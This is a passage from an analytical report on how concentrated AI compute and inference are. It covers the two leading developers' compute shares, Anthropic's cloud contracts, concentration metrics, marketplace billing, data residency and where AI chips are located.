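That gives 41 per cent after two and a half years and 84 per cent after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, and the result depends heavily on how fast the rest of the world builds. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts average growth in global capacity since 2022 at about 3.3-fold a year. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* gives the most recent figure, 2.6-fold.

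| World growth per year | Two companies' share after 2.5 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold (Emberson) | 32% | 52% |
| 3-fold (Epoch AI's illustration) | 41% | 84% |
| 2.6-fold (Li) | 59% | Over 100%, so impossible |

The slower rate looks like the better guide. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, growth in the total stock will eventually settle at the same rate.

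Fourfold growth for the two companies is also plausible, at least for 2026. Josh You found that compute spending has been rising about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and chips typically become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. But rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, so some of the added spending went to higher prices rather than more compute.

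Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, has made the bolder forecast that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, a chart from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Patel expects the industry to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, with the two companies taking half of new capacity by the end of 2027. New chips do three to five times as much work per watt, so the added capacity will soon provide more compute than everything built before it.

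If two companies take exactly half of the compute added each year, their share of the total approaches half but never passes it. To hold most of the world's compute in 2028, they would have to take well over half of what the industry adds that year.

The trend will stop eventually, because once the two companies use nearly all the world's compute, they can grow only as fast as the total does. Epoch AI puts spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year. Keeping up fourfold growth would then mean more than doubling that amount every year, which would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Competitors' growth could bring the limit closer. If all five frontier developers started with a combined 38 per cent of the world's compute and quadrupled theirs each year while the world's total tripled, they would be using all of it in a little over three years.

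Politics may be the more immediate obstacle for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had expected to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reports that the company discussed revising its expectations after candidates who favour restrictions on data centres won in the November elections. A shortage of finance seems less likely to slow the two companies soon, since Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors provided for Anthropic's expansion, much of it before the company's revenue began growing quickly.

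### The companies Anthropic depends on

Anthropic's prospectus shows in unusual detail how a frontier developer obtains its compute. The amounts below for the three hyperscalers come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and the other two amounts come from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Terms |
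|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | The same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | The same |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Runs to 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice |
| Partners in "Anthropic Direct" | $125.2 billion | Rent over five years, excluding interest |

Press totals for Anthropic's commitments vary with what they include. Forlini puts them at $542 to $567 billion, while Downing gives $800 billion. Downing's figure may include conditional arrangements, which Cape Fear Advisors (2026) puts at $213.8 billion in *Anthropic, Amended*.

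The contracts with SpaceX are the least secure. Once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, Anthropic will owe it about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of about $39 billion on all its compute. Either company can give notice on one agreement from January 2027 and on the other from March, so Anthropic could lose all of the SpaceX capacity by the end of May. Much of the capacity that could replace it would arrive too late, since Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable arrangements to fall due by the end of September 2027.

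SpaceX also owns a competing developer, though it would forgo a great deal of money if it cancelled its contract with Anthropic. Its share of Anthropic's computing bill is probably larger than its share of Anthropic's computing, since it seems to charge high prices. Even so, SpaceX has become an important supplier of computing capacity. It had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, of which at least 280,000 went to Anthropic, and it has since rented others to Google. Morales (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that SpaceX is heading for 1.44 million chips. If most of those are Blackwells, the total in H100-equivalents would be much higher.

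The prospectus lists similar risks with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three sell AI products that compete with Claude, and they could put their own needs first when capacity is short. They can also learn about Anthropic's business from what it orders. But they are also investors in Anthropic and customers for its models, which gives them reasons to keep it supplied. Anthropic reduces its dependence on any one supplier partly with software that moves work between Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips.

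Anthropic Direct is meant to reduce this dependence further. Partners find the land and power and manage the buildings, while Anthropic leases the capacity without going through a hyperscaler's cloud. Anthropic still owns very little. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). OpenAI is also leasing sites, including one in a deal for more than five times the power it had at the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026).

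Epoch AI's financing study shows how complicated control can become. Investors are lending $34.5 billion to a company created to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Other investors lent $15.2 billion to build five data centres with a total of 1.43 gigawatts of IT power. A separate company owns each site and rents it to Fluidstack, a data-centre operator, which leases the space to Anthropic. Google's existing TPUs provide about 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that efficiency, the five sites could hold 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than Anthropic's estimated fleet at the end of 2025.

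Anthropic decides what runs on these machines as long as it pays. If it stopped paying, Broadcom, which guarantees most of the debt on the chips, could take over the lease or have the chips sold. Google supports the rent on the buildings and could take over Fluidstack's lease on at least one site if Fluidstack defaulted, though neither Google nor Broadcom appears as the owner.

Arrangements like these will make ownership statistics harder to interpret. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, more than half the TPU capacity Google owned at the end of 2025. Analysts can no longer assume that every TPU belongs to Google. The hyperscalers' 71 per cent share of ownership could therefore fall even as a few developers use more of the world's compute.

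Tracing the contracts takes documents from both sides. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships with suppliers, investors and hosts. Both sides named only four of them. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a cloud company, but its prospectus doesn't mention Akamai.

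## Measuring who serves the models

The company that runs a model and answers requests need not own the chips it uses. It may be the model's developer, a cloud company or a small firm with a few rented racks. Measuring how concentrated this business is requires estimating each provider's share, but revenue, surveys, user counts and token counts each produce a different ranking.

### Top-three share and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index

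Suppose six companies have 40, 30, 15, 5, 5 and 5 per cent of a market. The top-three share is the total for the three largest, or 85 per cent. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use when they review mergers, is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

40² + 30² + 15² + 5² + 5² + 5² = 2,800.

A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which is about 3.6 here. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. The index reflects dominance by a single company, which the top-three share can hide. If one company had 75 per cent and five others had 5 per cent each, the top-three share would still be 85 per cent, but the index would be 5,750.

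The top-three share is usually more helpful for oversight, because it is the part of the market a government would reach by supervising three companies. Small providers hardly affect the index. If 150 companies with 0.1 per cent each replaced the three with 5 per cent, the index would fall only from 2,800 to about 2,727, but a government would have to supervise 153 companies instead of 6 to cover the whole market.

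### Revenue

Anthropic earned $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Strauss and O'Reilly. OpenAI earned $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. If these were the only two companies in the market, Anthropic would have 63 per cent of it.

That overstates Anthropic's lead, because Anthropic records partner sales in full and OpenAI often doesn't. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion by its own method, and that the $70 billion news outlets reported in September came from an attempt to apply Anthropic's method. If the same ratio held for the whole third quarter, OpenAI's revenue would be $14 billion by Anthropic's method, and Anthropic's share would drop to 55 per cent.

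Annualised figures can also mislead, because they project a short period over a full year. OpenAI's September rate was almost $50 billion, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. That is almost $12.5 billion a quarter, well above what OpenAI earned in the third quarter. Comparisons between companies also need figures from the same period. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, gives Anthropic's revenue as $4.731 billion in the first quarter and $11.555 billion in the second, so using the wrong quarter could put a comparison off by more than a factor of two.

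Even with perfect accounts, revenue is a biased measure of inference because it depends on price. A provider that charges a tenth as much per token needs ten times the traffic to earn the same revenue, so the cheaper Chinese models seem less important than they are. Revenue also leaves out OpenAI's free users. Google is hard to rank because its revenue from Gemini is spread across cloud contracts, subscriptions and advertising.

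### Surveys and user counts

Asking customers which models they use avoids the accounting problem. In a mid-2025 survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2025), Anthropic had 32 per cent of business use, OpenAI 25, Google 20, Meta 9 and DeepSeek 1. According to AIgazine, in a later Menlo survey Anthropic had about 40 per cent, OpenAI 27, Google 21 and Meta 8.

The top-three share rose from 77 to 88 per cent between the two surveys, but part of the rise may come from asking different people. The first survey covered 150 technical decision-makers, according to TechBriefly (2025), and the second covered 500 American executives. Menlo has also invested substantially in Anthropic, according to TechBriefly. The mid-2025 figures cover larger American companies and financially successful start-ups but exclude consumer products, according to heise online's *Changing of the guard*, so they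 leave out most use of ChatGPT.

A survey of large companies by a16z, another venture capital firm, ranks the developers differently, with OpenAI receiving about 56 per cent of respondents' spending on models. Menlo asked about use in finished products rather than spending, which may explain some of the disagreement. I wouldn't rely on either survey for more than the names of the leading companies.

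One customer can use several providers, so counts of users can't be read as shares. a16z cites a panel of about 1,000 companies in which around 85 per cent used OpenAI and nearly 55 per cent used Anthropic, a total of about 140 per cent. Consumer figures overlap in the same way and often cover different periods. Google publishes a monthly count for its Gemini app, which passed 1 billion in 2026, while OpenAI publishes a weekly one for ChatGPT.

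A user count also counts someone who asks one question a month the same as someone who runs agents all day. This would understate Anthropic's usage the most. In 2025 it earned about $3.8 billion from customers who pay by usage and $789 million from subscriptions, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症”* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site.

### Tokens, and who uses OpenRouter

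Token counts track the amount of inference more closely. Google's 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month are about a quarter of the 13 quadrillion that Epoch AI's source estimated for the whole world. Anthropic publishes no such total, and OpenAI's figure covers only its API and is more than a year old.

OpenRouter publishes much more detail about the requests it passes to model providers. The table compares its figures for the week beginning 19 October 2026 with Menlo's surveys. Ranges are shown for the index because some companies are unnamed.

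| Share (%) | Menlo, mid-2025 | Menlo, late 2025 | OpenRouter requests, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 32 | 40 | 5.5 |
| OpenAI | 25 | 27 | 18.5 |
| Google | 20 | 21 | 20.1 (probably Google) |
| Meta | 9 | 8 | – |
| DeepSeek | 1 | – | 26.5 |
| Z.ai | – | – | 10.7 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | – | – | 4.7 |
| Top three | 77 | 88 | 65 |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 2,130–2,230 | 2,830–2,850 | 1,630–1,640 |

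Anthropic leads both surveys but has only half as many requests as Z.ai on OpenRouter. Much of this difference arises because OpenRouter's customers are developers who want to switch easily between models, often to save money. A bank that buys Claude through its Amazon account has little reason to use a routing service, and people who use the ChatGPT or Gemini apps don't appear in OpenRouter's data. The data also leaves out requests that users keep private.

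Free offers distort the ranking further. Two of the week's ten most-used models, from MiniMax and Nvidia, were free, and together they handled 15 per cent of the top ten's tokens. Tunguz (2026), an investor who analysed OpenRouter's data, found that open-weight models handled 69.1 per cent of the tokens OpenRouter attributed to named models in one week of mid-2026, but adds that open models are still only a fraction of overall inference.

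OpenRouter handles a substantial amount of traffic. In the thirty days to late October, its ten most-used models alone processed about 440 trillion tokens, nearly a third of what Google's own APIs processed in an average month of the third quarter. But its customers can change models within days. DeepSeek's newest small model became the most-used on the service after its traffic rose almost fivefold in a week. In an earlier OpenRouter ranking, apparently from 2025, xAI led with 28.6 per cent of tokens and DeepSeek had 5.4 per cent. By October 2026 xAI was no longer among the developers named in the list, so it had no more than 1.8 per cent of requests.

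The earlier ranking counts tokens and the newer one counts requests, so the comparison is rough. Because agents send much longer requests than people do, a developer whose models are popular for agents will have a larger share of tokens than of requests.

### Who hosts the open-weight models

DeepSeek's 26.5 per cent covers all requests for its models, whichever company ran them. Commercial hosts such as Baseten and Together AI run open-weight models on chips they own or rent and charge by the token. The large clouds and Nvidia also host these models. A ranking of developers therefore can't show how concentrated hosting is.

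If DeepSeek answered half of the requests for its own models and five hosts shared the other half equally, the index would fall from about 1,630 to about 1,140. If a single host instead answered every request for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Qwen models, it would have 41.9 per cent of the market and the index would rise to about 2,540. The OpenRouter figures are compatible with both cases.

Settling this question would require token counts grouped by the company that ran the model. Each host has its own counts, but adding up a few hosts' announcements would miss the small hosts, which matter if people with something to hide prefer them. Even a complete list of commercial hosts would leave out companies that run a model only for themselves.

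### When a cloud company sells the model

Cloud marketplaces are the main complication in measuring who serves the leading closed models. A customer can buy Claude in at least five ways, and the company that sends the bill is often not the one that runs the model.

| How the customer buys | Who sends the bill | Who runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude through Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | Anthropic |
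| Claude Platform on AWS | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon |
| Claude on Google's Vertex AI | Google | Google |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's models from Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells Claude in both ways. It launched the Claude Platform in May 2026 (AWS, 2026). Customers sign in and pay through their Amazon accounts, but Anthropic operates the service. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* explains that with Bedrock, Amazon handles the data within its own systems. Google's Vertex AI works like Bedrock, according to API Evangelist's *Claude Platform on AWS* (2026).

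Microsoft Foundry customers can choose a version of Claude that runs on Microsoft's cloud, but even then Anthropic operates the inference, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. Microsoft therefore sells Claude without operating it, although it operates OpenAI's models itself.

Sales through marketplaces rose from 11 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 32 per cent in 2024 and 47 per cent in 2025, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, an article based on Reuters' reading of a confidential draft of the prospectus. The share was 48 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). These sales came to about $7.8 billion in those six months, compared with $2.16 billion in all of 2025.

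Anthropic itself runs some of the services the marketplaces sell, so the cloud companies ran the models behind at most 48 per cent of its revenue in that half-year. The true figure could be much lower, but Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it earns through each cloud. The cloud companies' share of Anthropic's tokens could also differ from their share of its revenue.

Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models are harder to see in the accounts. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded these sales at a fifth of their value. If Anthropic had recorded its marketplace sales the same way, its 2025 revenue would have been about $2.9 billion instead of $4.6 billion.

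The April 2026 agreement ended Microsoft's payments to OpenAI for these sales but left Microsoft with a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft could therefore double the number of requests it answers with OpenAI's models without increasing OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its own revenue until 2030, up to a cap, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

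Computing capacity gives a rough idea of Microsoft's share in serving OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's high estimate is that the machines Microsoft uses for those models have a quarter as much capacity as OpenAI's own total. If that is right, and OpenAI uses half of its own capacity to serve users, Microsoft did a third of the serving in 2025 (25 ÷ (25 + 50)). The real share is probably smaller.

### Why Epoch AI's estimate for Claude was lower

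Epoch AI estimated that marketplaces brought in roughly $1 billion for Anthropic in 2025, or 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue from inference. Strauss and O'Reilly's figure, which comes from the 2026 filing, is more than 40 per cent. Growth since 2025 can't explain the difference, because the prospectus gives 47 per cent for 2025.

The explanation is what Epoch AI was able to measure. It didn't have the marketplaces' sales, only a press report that Anthropic had paid its cloud partners $360 million in 2025. It assumed the partners kept between 20 and 40 per cent of each sale, because the same report put their part at about half of the gross margin. Dividing the fees by the two rates gives

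$360 million ÷ 40% = $0.9 billion

$360 million ÷ 20% = $1.8 billion.

Epoch AI's central figure is close to the lower result. According to 龙, Reuters calculated that Anthropic had paid about $351 million on sales of $2.16 billion, or about 16 per cent. Epoch AI's estimate of the fees was almost exactly right, but the rate was lower than any Epoch AI had considered. Both of the press report's figures could still be right, since half of a 32 per cent gross margin is 16 per cent.

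Epoch AI used its revenue figure to infer that serving Claude through the clouds took roughly a tenth of Anthropic's computing, but the correction makes that estimate look too low. If serving as a whole took 40 per cent of Anthropic's computing in 2025, and marketplace customers used computing in proportion to what they paid, they used 47 per cent of that 40, or 19 per cent of the total. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because free users pay nothing and subscribers may use more computing per dollar than customers who pay by usage.

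### Counting the same request several times

Suppose an accountant's software sends a question to Claude through OpenRouter. An OpenRouter engineer explains in Anthropic's announcement that OpenRouter reaches Claude at least partly through the Claude Platform on AWS. If the question takes that route, OpenRouter adds the request to its ranking, Amazon bills for it, Anthropic runs the model and records the revenue, and the software firm counts the accountant as its own user. Each company's figure can be correct, but adding them would count the same question four times.

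In a hypothetical example, a developer's model receives 100 requests. Sixty come directly from customers and 40 come through a marketplace, including 10 that a router sent there. The developer reports 100 requests, the marketplace 40 and the router 10. An analyst who adds these up gets 150 and wrongly concludes that the developer has 67 per cent of the market.

To avoid this, the analyst has to choose one role and assign each request to exactly one company in that role. If the role is developing the model, the developer's share is 100 per cent. If it is billing the final customer, the developer has 60 per cent, the marketplace 30 and the router 10. If it is operating the model, the developer has 100 per cent when the marketplace works like Foundry and 60 per cent when it works like Bedrock.

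The operator is the best starting point for oversight because it can stop the model from answering. The other roles still matter. For example, if Amazon closed a customer's account, that customer would lose access to the Claude Platform, even though Anthropic runs the platform.

Resellers can also make a developer's users look more concentrated than they are. Two unnamed customers each provided 12 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to 龙. If they sell software built on Claude, each could have millions of users.

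### Frontier models and national markets

The answer also depends on which models the market includes. Developers of closed models decide who may run them, so very few companies can serve the strongest ones. Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the models on the routes in the table above, and OpenAI's own service brings the total to five companies. Open-weight models don't have this limit because their weights are published.

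OpenRouter's data show how much this choice matters. Among requests for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models alone, the shares are about 42, 46 and 12 per cent, and the index rises from 1,630 to about 4,000. These figures still include small and old models as well as frontier ones. In one week, OpenRouter passed on at least 89 million requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that Google released in 2025.

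A proper measure would set a minimum level of capability, count the tokens of every model above it and group them by operator. The choice of minimum could decide the result. Counting models up to six months behind the strongest would have included DeepSeek-V4-Pro at its release, along with every company that hosts it, while a two-month limit would have excluded it.

A similar choice arises between measuring each country separately and measuring the whole world. If the world consisted of two countries of equal size, each with three equal providers, and citizens used only domestic providers, the top-three share within each country would be 100 per cent and the index would be 3,333. Worldwide, they would be 50 per cent and 1,667. Each government could supervise all the inference its citizens use by regulating three companies, but it could not supervise the other half of the world's inference.

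The five Chinese developers that OpenRouter names received 45.7 per cent of its requests, about the same as the 44.1 per cent that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic received together. American law may still reach some of the requests to Chinese models, since an American company may be hosting them. OpenRouter's data also provide little evidence about who serves people in China, since the named developers don't include ByteDance, which runs Doubao, one of the country's most popular chatbots. Even the lower estimate of China's token use is more than Google's total.

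The United States provided nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to 金融界, so more than a third came from customers in countries whose governments have less power over the company. Those customers may also have fewer providers to choose from. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that European customers could get data-residency guarantees for Claude through Bedrock and Vertex AI, but not through Foundry. A European hospital that needs such a guarantee would therefore have to buy Claude from Amazon or Google, which both run the model themselves.

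## Finding out where inference runs

Providers rarely publish how much inference each of their data centres handles. An analyst can narrow down where it runs by working out how close the machines must be to users, which countries customers insist on using, and where cloud companies have put suitable chips.

### How far away the machines can be

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. A request to a data centre 6,000 kilometres away, roughly the distance from London to northern Virginia, takes at least 30 milliseconds to arrive, and the reply takes another 30.

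Real connections are slower because cables don't follow the shortest route, and because opening an encrypted connection usually takes a few round trips before the software can send the request. Cerebrium's *Where Latency Goes in an AI Inference Pipeline* reports network delays of 150 to 250 milliseconds for a London user calling a service in Virginia, and 30 to 70 when the service is nearby. Distance therefore adds 120 to 180 milliseconds on a new connection, and closer to the minimum of 60 on one that is already open. Cerebrium hosts AI applications and has a reason to stress distance, but the figures are plausible.

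Whether the delay matters depends on how long the rest of the task takes. Suppose a model needs 500 milliseconds to produce its first token and 8 milliseconds for each later one. The 500 is an assumption, since the real wait depends on the prompt and the queue, while the 8 follows from Epoch AI's fitted model of Kimi K2.6. Suppose also that a voice service spends 300 milliseconds turning speech into text and back, and that a robot corrects its balance every 20 milliseconds.

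| Use | Time with no distance | Added by 6,000 km | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat reply of 300 tokens | 2.9 seconds | 0.06–0.18 seconds | 2–6% |
| Voice call, until the answer starts | 0.8 seconds | 0.06–0.18 seconds | 8–23% |
| Agent making 200 calls in sequence, 500 tokens each | 15 minutes | 12–36 seconds | 1–4% |
| Robot correcting its balance | 0.02 seconds | 0.06–0.18 seconds | 300–900% |

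Distance delays a chat reply only once, because later tokens follow the first without waiting for the user. It delays the agent 200 times, but each call takes so long that the total time hardly changes. Both can therefore run on another continent. It is less clear whether a voice call can, because an extra fifth of a second is noticeable in conversation, though people put up with similar delays on international phone calls.

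Only the robot needs a nearby machine. If the network could take up 5 milliseconds of each cycle, the machine would have to be within 500 kilometres, but most designers would put that model on the robot instead. A distant model could still choose the robot's next task. Even Akamai, which sells computing at many small sites, describes large-scale inference as only moderately sensitive to delay and reserves the sites nearest to users for real-time decisions.

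Faster models would make distance matter more. If each of the agent's calls took a tenth as long, the job would take 90 seconds and distance would add 13 to 40 per cent. The developer could avoid most of this delay by running the agent's software next to the model, so that only the first request and the final result cross the ocean.

Response time can occasionally reveal where a machine is, because a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. But language models usually take much longer to reply, and outsiders can't tell how much of that time was computation. A quick connection doesn't prove that the model is nearby either. Google Cloud's *Where your data lives and is processed* explains that Google's global service ends the encrypted connection as close to the customer as possible, then can send the request anywhere in the world.

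### Stored in one country, processed in another

Many customers care less about delay than about which country their data are in. A data residency promise can cover where a company stores data, where it processes them, or both. OpenAI lets eligible API customers choose among ten regions for storage, but it confines inference to the chosen region only in the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. A customer in Tokyo can store its files in Japan, but they may be processed in another country.

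OpenAI began storing European customers' data in Europe in February 2025, according to its *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025), but eligible organisations using ChatGPT could not keep inference there until January 2026. The guarantee on inference covers only work done on the AI chips. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* says that the company may still route requests, check logins and extract text from an uploaded PDF outside the region.

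The table shows where customers of the main services can keep inference. The entries for Claude on the three clouds come from Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*.

| Service | Where customers can keep inference |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | United States, Europe, United Arab Emirates |
| OpenAI's models from Microsoft | United States, European Union or Asia-Pacific zones; some models in a single country |
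| Gemini on Google Cloud | United States or European Union; some models in a single country |
| Claude through Anthropic's API | United States |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | United States, Canada, Europe, Asia-Pacific |
| Claude on Google Cloud | United States, Europe, Asia-Pacific |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | United States, with Europe "coming soon" |

Companies define "Europe" differently. OpenAI's region is the European Economic Area plus Switzerland, and OpenRouter's *In-Region Routing* adds the United Kingdom. Microsoft calls its zone the European Union but includes data centres in Norway and Switzerland, which aren't members. Knowing only that a request stayed in "Europe" is therefore not enough to determine which country's courts have power over the machine, or even whether EU law applies there.

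Where inference runs is even less clear in Asia-Pacific. *If You Pick Azure's Data Zone, How Much Actually Stays in Japan?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes an IT manager who had written in an approval document that choosing Microsoft's data zone kept the company's data in Japan. Microsoft promised to store the data there, but its documentation allowed it to process prompts in "any Asia Pacific nation" and didn't list the countries.

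Keeping inference in Japan would have left the company with fewer models. In September 2026, Hamamoto counted 37 OpenAI models available from Microsoft's Tokyo-area region with worldwide processing, 5 with Asia-Pacific processing, and 5 with processing in Japan on ordinary pay-as-you-go terms. Three of the five processed in Japan turn text into numbers for search rather than write answers. Customers who reserved capacity in Japan in advance could choose from 15 models, but not the GPT-5.6 family.

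The UAE has a similar lag. tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* reported that GPT-5.2 was the only model available there at launch. OpenAI has since added GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, but not the GPT-6 models it serves elsewhere. A country that insists on local inference may therefore have less capable models running on its territory.

Keeping inference in one region can also cost more. OpenAI charges 10 per cent extra for it on newer models in its API, and Anthropic's *Data residency* lists the same surcharge for keeping Claude in the United States. On Amazon's cloud, some models cost less with worldwide routing than within one geography, according to AWS's *Regional availability by models*.

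Customers with no legal or contractual reason to restrict where their requests run will mostly let the provider choose, and they may not be able to find out which location it chose. Google Cloud warns that users of its global service can't control or know which region handles a request. Anthropic's API returns a field indicating where inference ran, but the documentation lists only "us" and "global" as settings.

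Requests sent through regional products therefore give only a minimum for local inference. If European customers send 100 requests and restrict 20 of them to Europe, between 20 and 100 run there. Providers don't publish the total number of requests or the number restricted to a region.

### The laws and contracts behind the restrictions

European data protection law generally allows companies to send personal data outside Europe, though many customers assume it is stricter. It sets conditions for sending the data to countries without adequate protection, and keeping inference in Europe is a simple way to avoid some of those conditions.

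Other rules address location more directly. According to tbreak, requirements to keep data in the country are spreading across the UAE's government, healthcare and finance sectors. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act has four tiers based on both European ownership and location, and aims to keep foreign providers out of the most sensitive work, according to Tech Policy Press.

Contracts and internal policies can be stricter than the law. InfoQ cites a practitioner on Reddit who said that a large Dutch bank forbids using Claude through Microsoft Foundry because Claude has no European processing zone there. This is only one anonymous account. InfoQ also reports that automatic safeguards can flag a prompt for review by Anthropic's safety staff, and the data can then leave Microsoft's cloud. A bank that forbids such transfers would also limit Anthropic's ability to investigate misuse.

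Providers have responded by opening more sites. Microsoft planned to offer in-country processing for its Copilot office assistant in 15 countries by the end of 2026, starting with Australia, India, Japan and the United Kingdom. When it opened a group of data centres in Hyderabad, its announcement quoted an analyst who called proximity and sovereignty "baseline requirements" for Indian companies. Proximity within India can hardly matter much for chat, given the delays above, so the legal and political reasons are probably stronger.

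### Why power and batching pull in opposite directions

Inference is easier than training to spread across many sites because each site needs little power. The 72-chip rack in Epoch AI's Kimi K2.6 example draws about 150 kilowatts, less than a ten-thousandth of OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025.

But small sites may use their chips inefficiently. By Epoch AI's formulas, a rack that handles 870 requests at a time answers about six times as many per second as one that handles 100. A country with few simultaneous requests would pay much more per answer than if it shared machines with its neighbours. Sharing across time zones also helps, because one country's users are asleep when another's are busy. Providers therefore have good reason to offer zones covering many countries, whatever their customers would prefer.

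Negotiations over data centres often go beyond electricity supply. AII's *Sovereignty Gap in Compute* (2026) describes meetings about data centres in London, Brussels and Washington in late 2025 that began with grid connections and ended with control, jurisdiction and trust.

### Counting countries with AI chips

Cloud companies publish where customers can rent each type of chip, so an analyst can at least find out which countries have them. For *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins listed every cloud region (a cluster of linked data centres in one area) that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent had in October 2023, and recorded which of five Nvidia chips each region offered. They also interviewed ten experts to help explain the pattern.

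They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of them, in 30 countries, had at least one of the chips. China had 27 of those 101 regions and the United States had 22, together almost half. The American regions had much better chips. Eight of the nine regions offering the H100, then the newest, were in the United States, and the ninth was in the Netherlands.

The researchers counted a country as suited to training if it had the H100 or the A100, its predecessor from 2020. Seventeen countries qualified, a group the researchers called the Compute North. Another 13, the Compute South, had only the V100 from 2017, which they considered adequate for inference. They called everywhere else a Compute Desert, where people who use cloud AI depend entirely on machines abroad.

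Export controls explain part of this. American rules had stopped sales to China of A100s, H100s and two variants Nvidia made to comply with earlier limits, but not of V100s. The controls don't explain why most other countries also had older chips. The interviewees suggested that new chips reach American sites first, and that cloud companies concentrate training capacity where the first large AI developers were, because customers elsewhere can send their training jobs there. They expected inference to be more evenly spread because delay makes uses such as voice assistants work less well.

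The inference category is outdated. Holding Kimi K2.6's parameters alone would take 16 V100s with 32 gigabytes of memory each, leaving almost no memory for users' requests. A country with a few V100s in 2023 could run small models for its own citizens, but it couldn't have served anything close to today's strongest models on a useful scale.

The same researchers repeated the census in 2025, covering nine providers and adding the European companies Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports the results.

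| | October 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers covered | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| – in the United States | 22 | 26 |
| – in China | 27 | 22 |
| – in the European Union | 11 | 27 |
| Countries with chips suited to training | 17 | 24 |
| Countries with chips suited only to inference | 13 | 9 |

The American and Chinese share of regions fell from 49 to 36 per cent. Some of that drop comes from adding three European providers to the census, so the trend towards dispersal is weaker than it looks. Argentina, Chile and Peru had V100s in 2023, but by 2025 Brazil was the only South American country with AI chips in the census. The cloud companies may have retired their old chips in those three countries, or the researchers may have changed which chips they counted.

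Microsoft added cloud regions in Malaysia and Indonesia in 2025 and planned others in India and Taiwan for 2026, although a new region doesn't necessarily have many AI chips.

The larger problem is that both censuses count regions rather than chips, so a region with a hundred chips counts the same as one with a hundred thousand. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, which adopts the same method for governments, acknowledges this. The 2023 census also left out Google's TPUs and companies' private clusters, such as Meta's. The United States had 20 per cent of the regions with AI chips in 2025, but 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity, according to an industry estimate from that year. Counting regions works well for finding out which governments have any machines within reach, but it is a poor guide to how much inference runs on them.

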